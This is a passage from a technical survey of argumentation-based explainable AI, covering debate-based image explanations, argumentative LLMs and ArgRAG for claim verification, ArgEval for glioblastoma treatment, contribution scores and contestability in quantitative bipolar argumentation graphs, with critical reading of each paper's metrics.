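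The agents learn which features to put forward through reinforcement learning. The proponent's reward rises as it becomes more confident in the predicted class, while the opponent's reward falls as its own confidence in that class rises. The debate ends when they agree or when new features add little to earlier ones. Features attack or support only the prediction, never each other, so the opponent can't undermine an argument the way the bank's applicant did with her server log. The result is close to an ordered list of features for and against the prediction, from two points of view.

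Kori and colleagues tested the method on photographs of animal faces (AFHQ) and human faces (FFHQ). They used classifiers trained on correct labels, classifiers trained with 10% of the labels randomly switched ("biased"), and classifiers with random weights. They report two measures of faithfulness. Correctness is the share of test images for which the surrogate gives the true label. Completeness is the share for which it gives the classifier's answer, using only features from the debate. The table shows the results for DenseNet-121, one of two network types. "Best other" is the highest score among Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT (another attribution method), a version of SHAP, and LIME.

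| Classifier | Its accuracy | Correctness, debate | Correctness, best other | Completeness, debate | Completeness, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFHQ, correct labels | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| AFHQ, biased | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| AFHQ, random weights | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| FFHQ, correct labels | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| FFHQ, biased | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
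| FFHQ, random weights | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.41 |

Correctness is a poor measure of faithfulness here, as it was for Vilone and Longo's rules. The biased FFHQ classifier classified about 61% of the images correctly, while the surrogate, using the full set of features, classified about 91% correctly. If both figures use the same labels, the surrogate must have disagreed with the classifier on at least 30% of the images.

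Completeness does compare the surrogate with the classifier, and the debates scored far higher on it than the other methods. But the classifier's output determines which two agents debate, and so which codebooks supply the arguments. The surrogate could therefore predict much of that output just from which codebooks the features come from, regardless of what the features show. A control with features picked at random from the same two codebooks would show how much of the score comes from this. Neither measure tests whether the order of the debate or the agents' changes of stance correspond to anything in the classifier.

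The debates often ended without agreement. For the AFHQ classifier with 96% accuracy, the agents agreed on only 24% of the images. Kori and colleagues write that agents agree less about "uncertain" classifiers, meaning those with random weights, but agreement on AFHQ was 26% when this type of network had random weights. They also treat high agreement as a sign that the codebooks of different classes have mixed, so a user can't take it as evidence that the classifier's answer is safe.

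## Language models whose verdict is computed from an argument graph

In Kori and colleagues' method, two agents argue about an answer that the classifier has already given, and their arguments cannot change it. A large language model can instead write arguments for and against a possible answer first, and a gradual semantics then computes the final answer from them. These arguments are ordinary sentences, so a reader can dispute them without having to interpret a word cloud or an image patch.

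In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) call such a system an ArgLLM and use it for claim verification, which means deciding whether a statement is true or false.

### From a claim to a verdict

An ArgLLM needs no extra training. It processes a claim in four steps:

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or replies "N/A" if it has nothing convincing to offer.
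2. In a new prompt, the model rates from 0% to 100% how good a case each argument makes. The rating becomes the argument's base score.
3. The claim gets a base score too, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own rating of how likely the claim is to be true.
4. A gradual semantics computes the claim's strength. The verdict is "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

In a deeper version, the model also writes one argument for and one against each of the first two arguments, for a total of seven including the claim.

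The semantics is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". For a claim with base score b, one supporter of strength s and one attacker of strength a, the rule is

strength = b + (1 − b) × (s − a), if s is at least as large as a

strength = b − b × (a − s), if a is larger than s

One of Freedman and colleagues' examples is the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough. The supporting argument is that milk is a traditional remedy, and the attacking argument is that no scientific study has confirmed the benefit. Suppose the base scores are 0.5 for the claim, 0.8 for the supporting argument and 0.6 for the attacking argument. The claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the system accepts it. If a reader thinks the lack of studies matters more and raises the attacking argument's score to 0.9, the claim's strength becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1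 = 0.45, and the verdict changes to "false".

In the deeper version, the attacker can also lose strength. If a counterargument of strength 0.5 attacks it and nothing supports it, its strength drops from 0.9 to 0.45. The claim then ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.675, and the verdict is "true" again. When an argument has several supporters or several attackers, DF-QuAD combines each group by multiplying their distances from 1 and subtracting the product from 1. Supporters of strength 0.8 and 0.5 therefore have a combined strength of 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

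With a neutral base score and only two arguments, the rule reduces to 0.5 + (s − a) / 2, so the verdict depends only on which argument the model rated higher. If the model sets the claim's base score, the arguments have less influence. For example, a claim that starts at 0.9 stays "true" unless the attacker's score exceeds the supporter's by more than about 0.44.

Freedman and colleagues' main illustration, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, shows how much this base score can matter. The supporting argument has a score of 0.85, the attacking one 0.70, and the claim ends with a strength of 0.75. With a neutral base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD would give only 0.575. To reach 0.75, the claim needs a base score of about 0.71, so the two arguments added only about 0.04.

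### What the arguments add to accuracy

Freedman and colleagues built their tests from existing question-and-answer datasets. A language model rewrote the questions and answers as claims, which the researchers checked and corrected. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim tests reasoning, and MedClaim draws on medical board exams and includes background information with each claim. Each test has 500 claims, half of them true.

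The tests covered seven models: Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma, Gemma 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini. The MedClaim tests also included the larger GPT-4o. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracies are weak evidence of what current models can do.

In the three baselines, the model answered "true" or "false" directly, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, or reasoned step by step before answering (chain-of-thought). The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o mini on each dataset, the accuracy of GPT-4o on MedClaim, and the average over all 22 combinations of model and dataset.

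| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim | MedClaim, GPT-4o | Average of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Confidence | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Two arguments, neutral claim | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Six arguments, neutral claim | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
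| Two arguments, model rates claim | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Six arguments, model rates claim | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain-of-thought, which is roughly right for the versions in which the model rates the claim. But the prompt for that rating is almost identical to the confidence baseline's, and adding two arguments to the rating raised average accuracy from 66.4% to 66.7%. Average accuracy was 61% when the verdict depended on the arguments alone.

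In the more accurate versions, then, most of the accuracy could come from the model's initial rating, a single number for which it gives no reason. Readers can see and change this number because it is part of the graph. But someone who read only the two arguments might think the arguments decided the verdict, even if the rating largely determined it. It would help to know how often the arguments reverse the verdict that the rating alone would give.

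### What a correction guarantees

A user can contest a verdict by changing a score or adding an argument, and DF-QuAD then recomputes it. In one example, Mixtral wrongly judged a claim false because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true". *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive system for this kind of reasoning. Other researchers have developed algorithms that find which changes would reverse a verdict.

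Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, adding an argument that favours the claim, or raising the base score of one, never lowers the claim's strength. Doing either with an argument that counts against the claim never raises the claim's strength. An argument favours the claim if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, so an argument that attacks an attacker of the claim favours the claim.

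According to the paper's introduction, these guarantees mean that a change will have a measurable effect on the output, but the proof only rules out an effect in the wrong direction. For example, if a claim already has a supporter of strength 1, adding another changes nothing. The quadratic energy semantics satisfies stricter versions of both properties and was only slightly less accurate in the experiments.

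Neither semantics includes a check on whether the user's adjustments are right, so someone who dislikes a verdict can lower the scores of sound arguments until it changes. This kind of guarantee lets users control the calculation, which helps a careful reviewer but doesn't make the final answer more accurate.

### Arguments taken from retrieved documents

An ArgLLM's arguments come from the model's memory and may be false. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *ArgRAG*, take the arguments from documents instead. Their starting point is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages related to a question and the model reads them before answering. In ArgRAG, the model only labels the passages:

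1. The search program finds the five or ten passages that best match the claim. Each passage becomes an argument, and every argument, including the claim, gets a base score of 0.5.
2. The model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The system discards irrelevant passages.
3. The model identifies which of the remaining passages support or contradict one another. These edges run in both directions.
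4. The quadratic energy semantics computes the strengths. The system accepts the claim if its strength is at least 0.5.

This semantics subtracts the total strength of an argument's attackers from that of its supporters. If the difference E is positive, the argument's strength moves from its base score towards 1 by a fraction E² / (1 + E²) of the distance. If E is negative, the strength moves towards 0 by the same fraction. The edges between passages form cycles, so the program repeats the calculation, as with Potyka's semantics.

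Zhu and colleagues use the example claim that drinking coffee improves cognitive performance. Two passages support it, one contradicts it, and two are excluded because they are about other health effects. The final strengths are 0.52 and 0.61 for the supporting passages, 0.39 for the contradicting one, and 0.67 for the claim. If a user thinks the study behind the first supporting passage is poor and the contradicting study is good, and changes those passages' base scores to 0.1 and 0.9, the claim's strength falls to 0.46 and the system rejects it.

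The system can also give explanations in words by naming an argument's strongest supporter and attacker. In the paper's example, the contradicting passage is "rejected because" of the second supporting passage, but the published strengths are consistent only if the first supporting passage is the contradicting passage's only attacker. This is probably a slip, but it shows that a verbal explanation can be wrong even when the graph behind it is correct.

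Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on two datasets, PubHealth and RAGuard. PubHealth contains public health claims with passages from Wikipedia, and RAGuard contains claims by US presidential candidates with often misleading passages from Reddit. The table gives accuracies in percent. "Best rival" is the highest accuracy among four other methods that use retrieved passages.

| | PubHealth, GPT-3.5 | PubHealth, GPT-4o mini | PubHealth, GPT-4.1 mini | RAGuard, GPT-3.5 | RAGuard, GPT-4o mini | RAGuard, GPT-4.1 mini |
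|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 82.6 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 72.5 |
| Best rival | 75.6 | 75.4 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| ArgRAG, ten passages | 83.8 | 85.5 | 89.8 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 80.4 |

The rival methods were usually less accurate with the passages than the model was without them. ArgRAG was more accurate than the model without passages in every case, by 1.2 to 7.9 percentage points.

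Part of this advantage may come from a fallback. If the model labels every passage irrelevant, ArgRAG asks it to judge the claim without them. In those cases ArgRAG uses the strong "no passages" baseline, while the rival methods keep the passages in the prompt. These verdicts also have no argument graph to explain them. Reporting accuracy separately for verdicts with and without a graph would show how much the argumentation contributes.

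The graph can also be very simple. Without edges between passages, every passage keeps its strength of 0.5, and the system accepts a claim if at least as many passages support it as contradict it. Zhu and colleagues found that this version, which amounts to counting votes, did better than the model without passages. Adding edges between passages raised accuracy further, particularly on RAGuard, so interaction between arguments seems to help when sources conflict. The choice between three gradual semantics made little difference.

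Using the search program's relevance scores as base scores gave worse results than giving every passage a base score of 0.5. But with equal scores, a careful study and an anonymous comment start with the same weight unless a user changes it. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) notes that systems like ArgRAG do not make the search itself interpretable. A reader can see which passages the search returned, but not why others were left out.

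### Corrections that apply to later cases

ArgLLMs and ArgRAG build a new graph for every claim, so a user who corrects a mistake may have to correct it again the next time. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, which is meant to avoid this by building one general graph for each possible decision and reusing it for every case.

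Dejl and colleagues tested the method on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model first read four clinical guidelines and listed the treatments they mention. The researchers kept nine common ones, including surgery, two doses of radiotherapy and the drug temozolomide. The model then wrote arguments for and against each treatment, scored them, and attached a condition to each argument. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a brain area with a critical function or the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, which measures how well a patient can manage daily life.

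For each new patient, the model only extracts the relevant facts from the description. A program removes every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, along with any arguments beneath it, and DF-QuAD then computes a score for each treatment. The model generates far less text this way than if it wrote new arguments for every patient.

The test used 360 invented patients, covering every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. The correct answers came from rules that an oncologist helped to write and also reviewed. Each treatment was "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended" for each patient. The models were gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. The ranges below cover the settings of each method.

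| Method | Label match, gpt-oss-20b | Label match, Qwen3-30B | Output, millions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores each treatment directly | 87.8% | 86.3% | 5.4–6.6 |
| ArgLLM adapted to this task | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% | 19.9–25.8 |
| ArgEval | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% | 0.6–2.3 |

The best version of ArgEval had the highest label match and used about a quarter as many tokens (words or parts of words) as asking the model directly. But its results varied widely with the settings, and Dejl and colleagues picked the best of eight versions using the same patients they tested them on. They suggest that a flaw in a general graph affects every later case. Letting the model set a treatment's starting score, which helped ArgLLMs, hurt ArgEval, probably because a treatment that is good in general can still be wrong for a particular patient.

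The label match is also a lenient measure. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", one from 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and one from 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If the endpoints count, 0.5 matches all three labels, so a program that gave every treatment 0.5 would always be right. Versions of ArgEval with a neutral starting score return exactly 0.5 whenever none of a treatment's arguments apply. Dejl and colleagues also report how well each method ranked the treatments, and giving every treatment 0.5 is less likely to earn a good score on that measure. The best version of ArgEval scored 0.977 out of 1 on ranking, compared with 0.953 for asking Qwen3-30B directly.

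The most interesting experiment tests what happens after a correction. Dejl and colleagues took a version with moderate results and looked at one patient for whom it had ranked high-dose radiotherapy and surgery above temozolomide, a suitable treatment. They found a different cause for each mistake:

- For radiotherapy, the graph contained the right objection, that elderly patients usually do better on the lower dose, but the supporting arguments outweighed it. Dejl and colleagues raised the scores of the attackers and lowered those of the supporters.
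- For surgery, the graph contained the right contraindications, but the model had failed to infer from the description that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus. Dejl and colleagues reworded the definitions of two of the facts that the model had to extract.

With these changes, the label match over all 360 patients rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, slightly higher than the match from asking gpt-oss-20b directly. The ranking score rose from 0.965 to 0.978.

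This is good evidence that a correction can carry over to other cases, but that happens more easily with the invented patients than it would in a clinic. A third of them have a tumour in the thalamus, so a single rewording could affect 120 cases, while real patients differ in many more ways. A bad correction would spread just as widely, and a doctor who changed a score because of one unusual patient might not notice the effect on others.

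The first correction is also more reliable than the second. It raises an attacker's score, and DF-QuAD guarantees that this can't strengthen the case for the treatment. No theorem gives a similar guarantee for the second, because its effect depends on how a language model responds to new wording.

A doctor may also want to know why one treatment ranked above another. When both options are arguments in the same QBAF, *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each of the other arguments contributes to the difference between them.

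### Faithful to the verdict, but not to the model

Freedman and colleagues describe their explanations as faithful and compare them to a decision tree, whose rules are what the tree computes. This is correct for the last step, because once the arguments, edges and scores exist, the verdict follows from them by arithmetic that anyone can repeat. There is no second model whose outputs might differ from the graph's, as there was with Vilone and Longo's rules.

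But the comparison with a decision tree doesn't extend to the inputs. A tree for loan applications tests facts such as income and debt, whereas an ArgLLM calculates its verdict from a language model's opinions. Suppose a bank used a tree with the single test "Does the manager trust the applicant?" The tree would be perfectly faithful to the bank's decision, but a rejected applicant still wouldn't know why the manager didn't trust her.

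Nothing in an ArgLLM's graph shows why the model wrote an argument or scored it 0.8 instead of 0.6. The score may reflect the argument's merits, or it may reflect whether the argument agrees with an answer the model learned in training. The graph would be the same in both cases. The presence of an argument also doesn't show that the model found it persuasive, because the prompt requires one on each side.

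Cocarascu and colleagues' work on film reviews had the same problem, since the graph showed how the system combined opinions but not how it had recognised them. The problem is more serious here because more of the result depends on the language model. In ArgRAG, the model supplies labels instead of scores. A reader can check a label against the passage more easily than a number. But if the model labels a passage irrelevant, the passage is left out of the graph.

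Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, argue that this kind of system exposes the reasoning process, whereas most explanation methods explain only the resulting decision. The system does expose how it combines the arguments. They also want every argument to link to its source text so that people can find unsupported claims. Such links would help readers judge whether an argument is true, but they wouldn't show what influenced its score.

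### Whether the scores can be trusted

A pilot test by Freedman and colleagues suggests that the scores depend heavily on the scoring prompt. They tried three scoring prompts with Mixtral on 200 claims from TruthfulClaim. With a neutral claim, two arguments and the same prompt for writing them, accuracy was 77% with one scoring prompt and 68% with another, although both showed the model the argument and the claim. Some of the difference may be chance, but a score of 0.8 might have been different if the prompt had been worded differently.

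Running the same claim twice can also produce different arguments and scores, because Freedman and colleagues used a setting that makes the model's output partly random. Zhu and colleagues set this randomness as low as possible. DF-QuAD is deterministic, but it only guarantees the same verdict for the same graph, and the graph can change between runs.

Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared ways of obtaining the scores and found that asking the model directly worked better than considerably more complex methods. They judged each method by how well the ArgLLM then verified claims, which is a reasonable test of whether the scores are useful. The test doesn't establish that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of arguments scored 0.8 are sound, or that a score reflects what led the model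 to its opinion. A model that recognised true claims and simply gave their supporting arguments high scores would do very well on this test.

Chain-of-thought has a similar weakness. A 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, cited by Dejl and colleagues, found that reasoning models' written steps can leave out factors that affect their answers. An ArgLLM is better in one respect, because its verdict has to follow from what it displays, while a chain-of-thought answer may not follow from the written steps. But a factor missing from the graph can still change the verdict by changing the scores. Suppose a claim's supporter scores 0.6 and its attacker 0.7, so the claim scores 0.45 and fails. If the prompt mentions that a famous professor believes the claim, the model might score the supporter 0.8 instead. The claim then scores 0.55 and passes, but the graph doesn't mention the professor.

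One could test for this directly by adding such hints to the prompt and checking whether the scores change even when no argument mentions the hints. One could also keep the arguments fixed, tell the model that the claim is true or false, and measure how far its ratings shift. A large shift would suggest that the scores reflect the model's view of the claim more than the quality of the arguments.

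None of the experiments with ArgLLMs, ArgRAG or ArgEval described here used a model released in 2026. The ArgEval paper appeared that year, but its two models date from 2025 and are small enough to run on modest hardware. More capable models might write better arguments and score them more consistently. They might also lose more accuracy by relying on arguments, if their direct answers improve faster than their ratings of arguments. GPT-4o, the strongest model in Freedman and colleagues' tests, judged 85% of the medical claims correctly when it answered directly and 74% when two arguments alone decided the verdict.

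## Explaining and changing the argument graph itself

Many argument graphs are too large to read, and even the compressed graphs from SpArX and ProtoArgNet can have hundreds of edges. A reader can't tell from a single edge how much an argument matters to the answer, because the argument's effect passes through other arguments and may take several routes. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining QBAFs themselves. Some score each argument or edge by its contribution to the result. Others find which numbers would have to change to get a different result, or explain why one argument ended up stronger than another.

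### Four ways to score an argument

*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) compares the scoring methods on a graph with three arguments, which can be read as part of a loan decision. "Her debts are high" attacks "grant the loan", and "she has a second loan" supports "her debts are high". Every base score is 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the second-loan argument raises the strength of the debts argument to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The debts argument then lowers the strength of "grant the loan" to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125.

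There are at least four ways to say how much the debts contributed to this result:

- Removal deletes the argument and measures the difference. Without the debts, "grant the loan" would keep its base score of 0.5, so their contribution is 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375.
- Intrinsic removal first deletes the edges that point to the argument, so the debts get no credit for the support they receive. Unsupported debts would lower the loan's strength from 0.5 to 0.25, a contribution of −0.25.
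- The Shapley method, which SHAP also uses, averages an argument's effect over every order in which the arguments could join the graph. The debts lower the loan's strength by 0.25 if they join first and by 0.375 if they join after the second loan, so their contribution is −0.3125.
- The gradient method measures how fast the loan's strength changes as the debts' base score rises slightly. The rate is −0.25.

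| Method | Her debts are high | She has a second loan |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Intrinsic removal | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Shapley | −0.3125 | −0.0625 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both arguments count against the loan under all four methods. But the second loan matters as much as the debts under the gradient method, a third as much under removal, and a fifth as much under Shapley.

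The disagreement can be larger. Kampik and colleagues also score the arguments in a QBAF that rates a film, where the acting and directing support the rating and the writing attacks it. Of the five arguments that affect the rating, the writing has the smallest influence by removal (−0.0042) and the largest by gradient (−0.21). Its base score is about 0.02, so deleting it changes little, but the rating would fall quickly if the criticism of the writing became stronger.

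The same methods can score edges. In the loan graph, each of the two edges has the same Shapley score as the argument it starts from, because that argument has no other outgoing edge. If an argument has several outgoing edges, their separate scores show which one carries most of its influence.

### What a score should satisfy

To help people choose between the methods, Kampik and colleagues propose principles that a contribution score might satisfy:

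- Directionality: an argument with no path to the conclusion scores zero.
- Contribution existence: if the conclusion's strength differs from its base score, at least one other argument has a score other than zero. In the quantitative version, the scores add up to the whole difference.
- Counterfactuality: a negative score means that deleting the argument would strengthen the conclusion, a positive score means that it would weaken it, and zero means that it would make no difference.
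- Local faithfulness: if the score is negative, slightly raising the argument's base score weakens the conclusion. If it is positive, doing so strengthens the conclusion.

The table shows which methods always satisfy these principles under DF-QuAD.

| Principle | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directionality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution existence | no | no | yes | no |
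| Scores add up to the difference | no | no | yes | no |
| Counterfactuality | yes | no | no | no |
| Local faithfulness | no | no | no | yes |

Removal and gradient scores both fail contribution existence in a simple example. Two arguments, each with strength 1, attack "grant the loan" and lower its strength from 0.5 to 0. Deleting either attacker changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the strength at 0, so removal gives both a score of zero. The gradient also gives both zero, and an applicant shown either set of scores would conclude that nothing counted against her. Shapley gives each attacker −0.25.

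The quadratic energy semantics avoids scores of exactly zero here, but a similar problem remains. If ten supporters of strength 1 raise a conclusion from 0.5 to about 0.995, each has a removal score of about 0.001 but a Shapley score of about 0.05.

Counterfactuality and local faithfulness can also conflict. An example from Kampik and colleagues can be read as a loan decision. The argument "she runs her own business" has a base score of 0.5 and supports three arguments with base scores of 0. Of these, "her income is high" supports the loan, while "her income is irregular" and "her debts are high" attack it. The loan's strength is 0.375, and it would be 0.5 without the business argument, so counterfactuality requires a negative score for that argument. But raising the argument's base score from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the loan's strength to 0.42, because the two attackers' combined effect is already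 near its maximum and the supporter's effect grows more. No score can therefore satisfy both principles.

These principles are of limited use for deciding which method is best. Removal satisfies counterfactuality by definition, and the gradient satisfies local faithfulness for much the same reason. The table mainly shows which question each method answers. An applicant who wants to know what would happen if the bank struck out an argument needs the removal score, while an engineer deciding which base score to measure more carefully needs the gradient.

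Kampik and colleagues also considered proximity, a principle under which an argument's score should be at least as large in magnitude as that of any argument that can reach the conclusion only through it. They left it out of their main list because they found no method that satisfied it. It is doubtful that a method should satisfy it. If strong evidence refutes the claim that an applicant has high debts, the refuted claim has almost no effect on the loan decision, while the refutation has a large effect.

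### Which numbers would have to change

An applicant can't tell from a contribution score how to get a different answer. For the three-argument graph, the loan's strength is 0.5 × (1 − b) × (1 − c), where b and c are the base scores of the debts and the second loan. Lowering either base score to 0 would double the strength from 0.125 to 0.25, but the smallest total change that doubles it is lowering both to about 0.29. Changing these two scores can't raise the loan's strength above 0.5, so if the bank requires 0.6, no explanation of this kind exists.

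*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* treats this as a search problem. The user specifies which arguments may change and the desired order of final strengths, such as "accept" above "reject". An explanation is any set of new base scores for the permitted arguments that produces this order. Limiting which arguments may change matters because an applicant can repay a loan but can't change her age. The best explanation has the smallest total change, and one whose total is at most ε larger is ε-approximate. The paper's heuristic search often finds explanations for small layered graphs, but outside some special cases there is no guarantee that one exists.

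One can also change the edge weights. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes a base score as the prior belief in an argument and an edge weight as the argument's relevance to the discussion. In the loan graph, either ignoring the second loan or giving the debts two-thirds of their current weight would raise the loan's strength to 0.25.

Yin and colleagues prove which strengths a conclusion can have when every weight must lie between 0 and 1. In a graph without cycles, its strength is lowest when attacks on the conclusion and all supports among the other arguments have weight 1, and every other edge has weight 0. Its strength is highest when all supports have weight 1 and all attacks have weight 0. Under the usual semantics, every value in between is attainable. For the loan graph, the range is 0.125 to 0.5.

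Their example shows why it is worth checking the range first. A film has a rating of 0.827, and a user would prefer 0.3. The film's base score is high and the arguments about it are weak, so the rating could not fall below about 0.78 even if the user ignored the acting and themes completely and gave full weight to the criticism of the writing. To reach 0.3, she would have to change the base scores or add an argument.

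To find suitable weights, their algorithm changes each weight by 0.00001, measures the effect on the conclusion's strength, then uses these effects to adjust all the weights slightly. It repeats this until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. On randomly generated graphs, it always succeeded, though sometimes only after restarting from different weights. The average time was at most 12.5 seconds, even for graphs with hundreds of edges. However, the target was always the midpoint of the attainable range. The algorithm also doesn't try to keep the changes few or small, and an answer that alters several hundred weights explains little to a user.

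### Why one conclusion rather than another

People who ask why a system chose one option often want to know why it didn't choose another. Suppose the bank's graph has a second conclusion, "offer a credit card", with a base score of 0.5, and only the second loan attacks it. The card ends with a strength of 0.25 and the loan with 0.125.

In their 2026 paper on contrastive explanations, Yin and colleagues subtract an argument's contribution to one conclusion from its contribution to the other. Measured by removal, the debts contribute 0 to the card and −0.375 to the loan, so they favour the card by 0.375. The second loan contributes −0.25 to the card and −0.125 to the loan. It counts against both but favours the loan by 0.125, which a list of reasons for each conclusion wouldn't make obvious.

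Subtraction also reduces the number of comparisons needed, because the score for the card over the loan equals the score for the card over an overdraft plus the score for the overdraft over the loan. A doctor with 30 possible treatments therefore needs only 29 comparisons for each argument and can work out the rest by addition.

The contrastive scores disagree with each other because the methods they build on disagree. In the gradient version, the debts favour the card exactly as much as the second loan favours the loan. Only the removal version always satisfies counterfactuality.

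The results can also differ from what a person would say. In Yin and colleagues' example, an animal has stripes and is a herbivore. Both features support "zebra", while "herbivore" supports "horse" and "stripes" attacks it. Yin and colleagues write that the stripes explain why the animal is a zebra rather than a horse, since horses are herbivores too. By removal, "stripes" scores 0.375, but "herbivore" scores −0.125 instead of zero, because it adds 0.25 to "horse" and only 0.125 to "zebra", which already has another supporter. The score is right about the graph, but a reader might wonder why being a herbivore counts against "zebra".

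### Whether the scores survive compression

These scores could make a compressed network easier to read if compression doesn't change them too much. Peacock and colleagues tested this on four datasets: Iris, breast cancer, COMPAS and a set of diabetes records. They scored the original network, averaged the scores of the neurons that SpArX merged, and compared the averages with the scores in the compressed graph. They used gradients to score arguments, with compression of up to 90%, and approximate Shapley scores for edges, with compression of up to 80%. The table shows the results at the highest compression for each.

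| Dataset | Rank correlation, arguments | Top ten arguments kept | Rank correlation, edges | Top ten edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.86 | 75% | 0.86 | 39% |
| Diabetes | 0.82 | 49% | 0.70 | 49% |
| Breast cancer | 0.82 | 47% | 0.72 | 28% |
| COMPAS | 0.93 | 53% | 0.78 | 62% |

Peacock and colleagues conclude that compression preserves argument scores well but not edge scores. The Spearman correlations in the table support the first claim for the list of arguments as a whole. But readers of an explanation look at the top of the list, and on three datasets about half of the ten most important arguments dropped out of the top ten. At 60% compression, about two-thirds stayed in the top ten on every dataset.

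The exception, Iris, is less impressive than it looks. Iris has four inputs and three classes, so compressing a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons by 90% leaves at most eight arguments, all of which are automatically in the top ten.

Another of their measures, the average change in an argument's rank, is hard to reconcile with the correlations. At 90% compression on COMPAS it was 31%, which they call relatively low. If that means 31% of the length of the list, it is close to the 33% expected from shuffling the list at random, whereas a rank correlation of 0.93 allows an average change of at most about 11%. As reported, the two measures can't both describe the same rankings, though they may treat ties differently or the percentage may mean something else.

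The evidence about edges is weaker still. Shapley scores for edges take so long to compute that the edge tests used networks with only 2 to 10 neurons per hidden layer, compared with 10 to 100 in the tests on arguments. The edge tests also used a different kind of score from the argument tests, so the poorer results might be due to the Shapley method rather than the edges. Peacock and colleagues suggest trying gradient scores for edges in future work.

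They also note that both kinds of score use graphs without edge weights. If the calculation ignored the sizes of the weights altogether, the strengths in these graphs would no longer match the neurons' outputs. The study would then measure how well two simplified graphs agree, which would not establish that either set of scores is right about the network.

### Changing the graph and changing the model

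When a system computes its decisions from an argument graph, a user can contest a decision by changing a base score or weight, adding a counterargument or, in AA-CBR, having the bank delete a past case. The system then applies the same semantics to the changed graph, and the result is the new decision.

A surrogate can recompute its answer in the same way, but this does not change the model it imitates. Suppose an applicant shows that one of Vilone and Longo's extracted rules is unreasonable, and the bank deletes it. The surrogate may now approve her, but the network will still refuse her, so the surrogate has become a less accurate description of the network.

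The bank can also try some changes on the model. Changing a fact about the applicant, such as lowering their debts, is easy to test because the graph and the network have the same inputs.

A change to a weight inside the graph is harder to carry over to the network. In Potyka's exact translation, each edge is one connection in the network, so the bank could make the same change in both. In a compressed graph, an edge stands for many connections. Peacock and colleagues found new weights that gave a compressed graph the desired output, divided each new weight equally among the original connections, and ran the full network. Depending on the dataset and the compression, the network reached the desired output in about 2% to 21% of cases, although its output moved closer in about 80% or more.

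Peacock and colleagues suspect that dividing the weights equally caused the problem, but their arithmetic may be partly responsible. Because SpArX averages weights over the receiving neurons, an edge of weight 0.5 into a pair of merged neurons should become two connections of 0.5. They give each connection 0.25 instead, so most of the restored weights are too small. The restored weights were still a useful starting point for a new search. For networks with at least 500 edges, starting from them at 90% compression cut the average search time by 43% to 87%.

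A change that corrects the result for one input may still be a bad way to correct a model, because a network uses the same weights for every input. In Peacock and colleagues' example from the Iris data, the search changes the result for one flower by lowering the five weights they show from between 6 and 13 to less than 1, which could alter the network's answers for many other flowers. Neither they nor Yin and colleagues report what happens to other inputs, whereas Dejl and colleagues checked all 360 invented patients after correcting ArgEval's graph. A bank that adjusted its network to satisfy one applicant would also need to check the results for others, since the change might lead the bank to refuse people it used to approve.

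## How faithfulness is defined and tested

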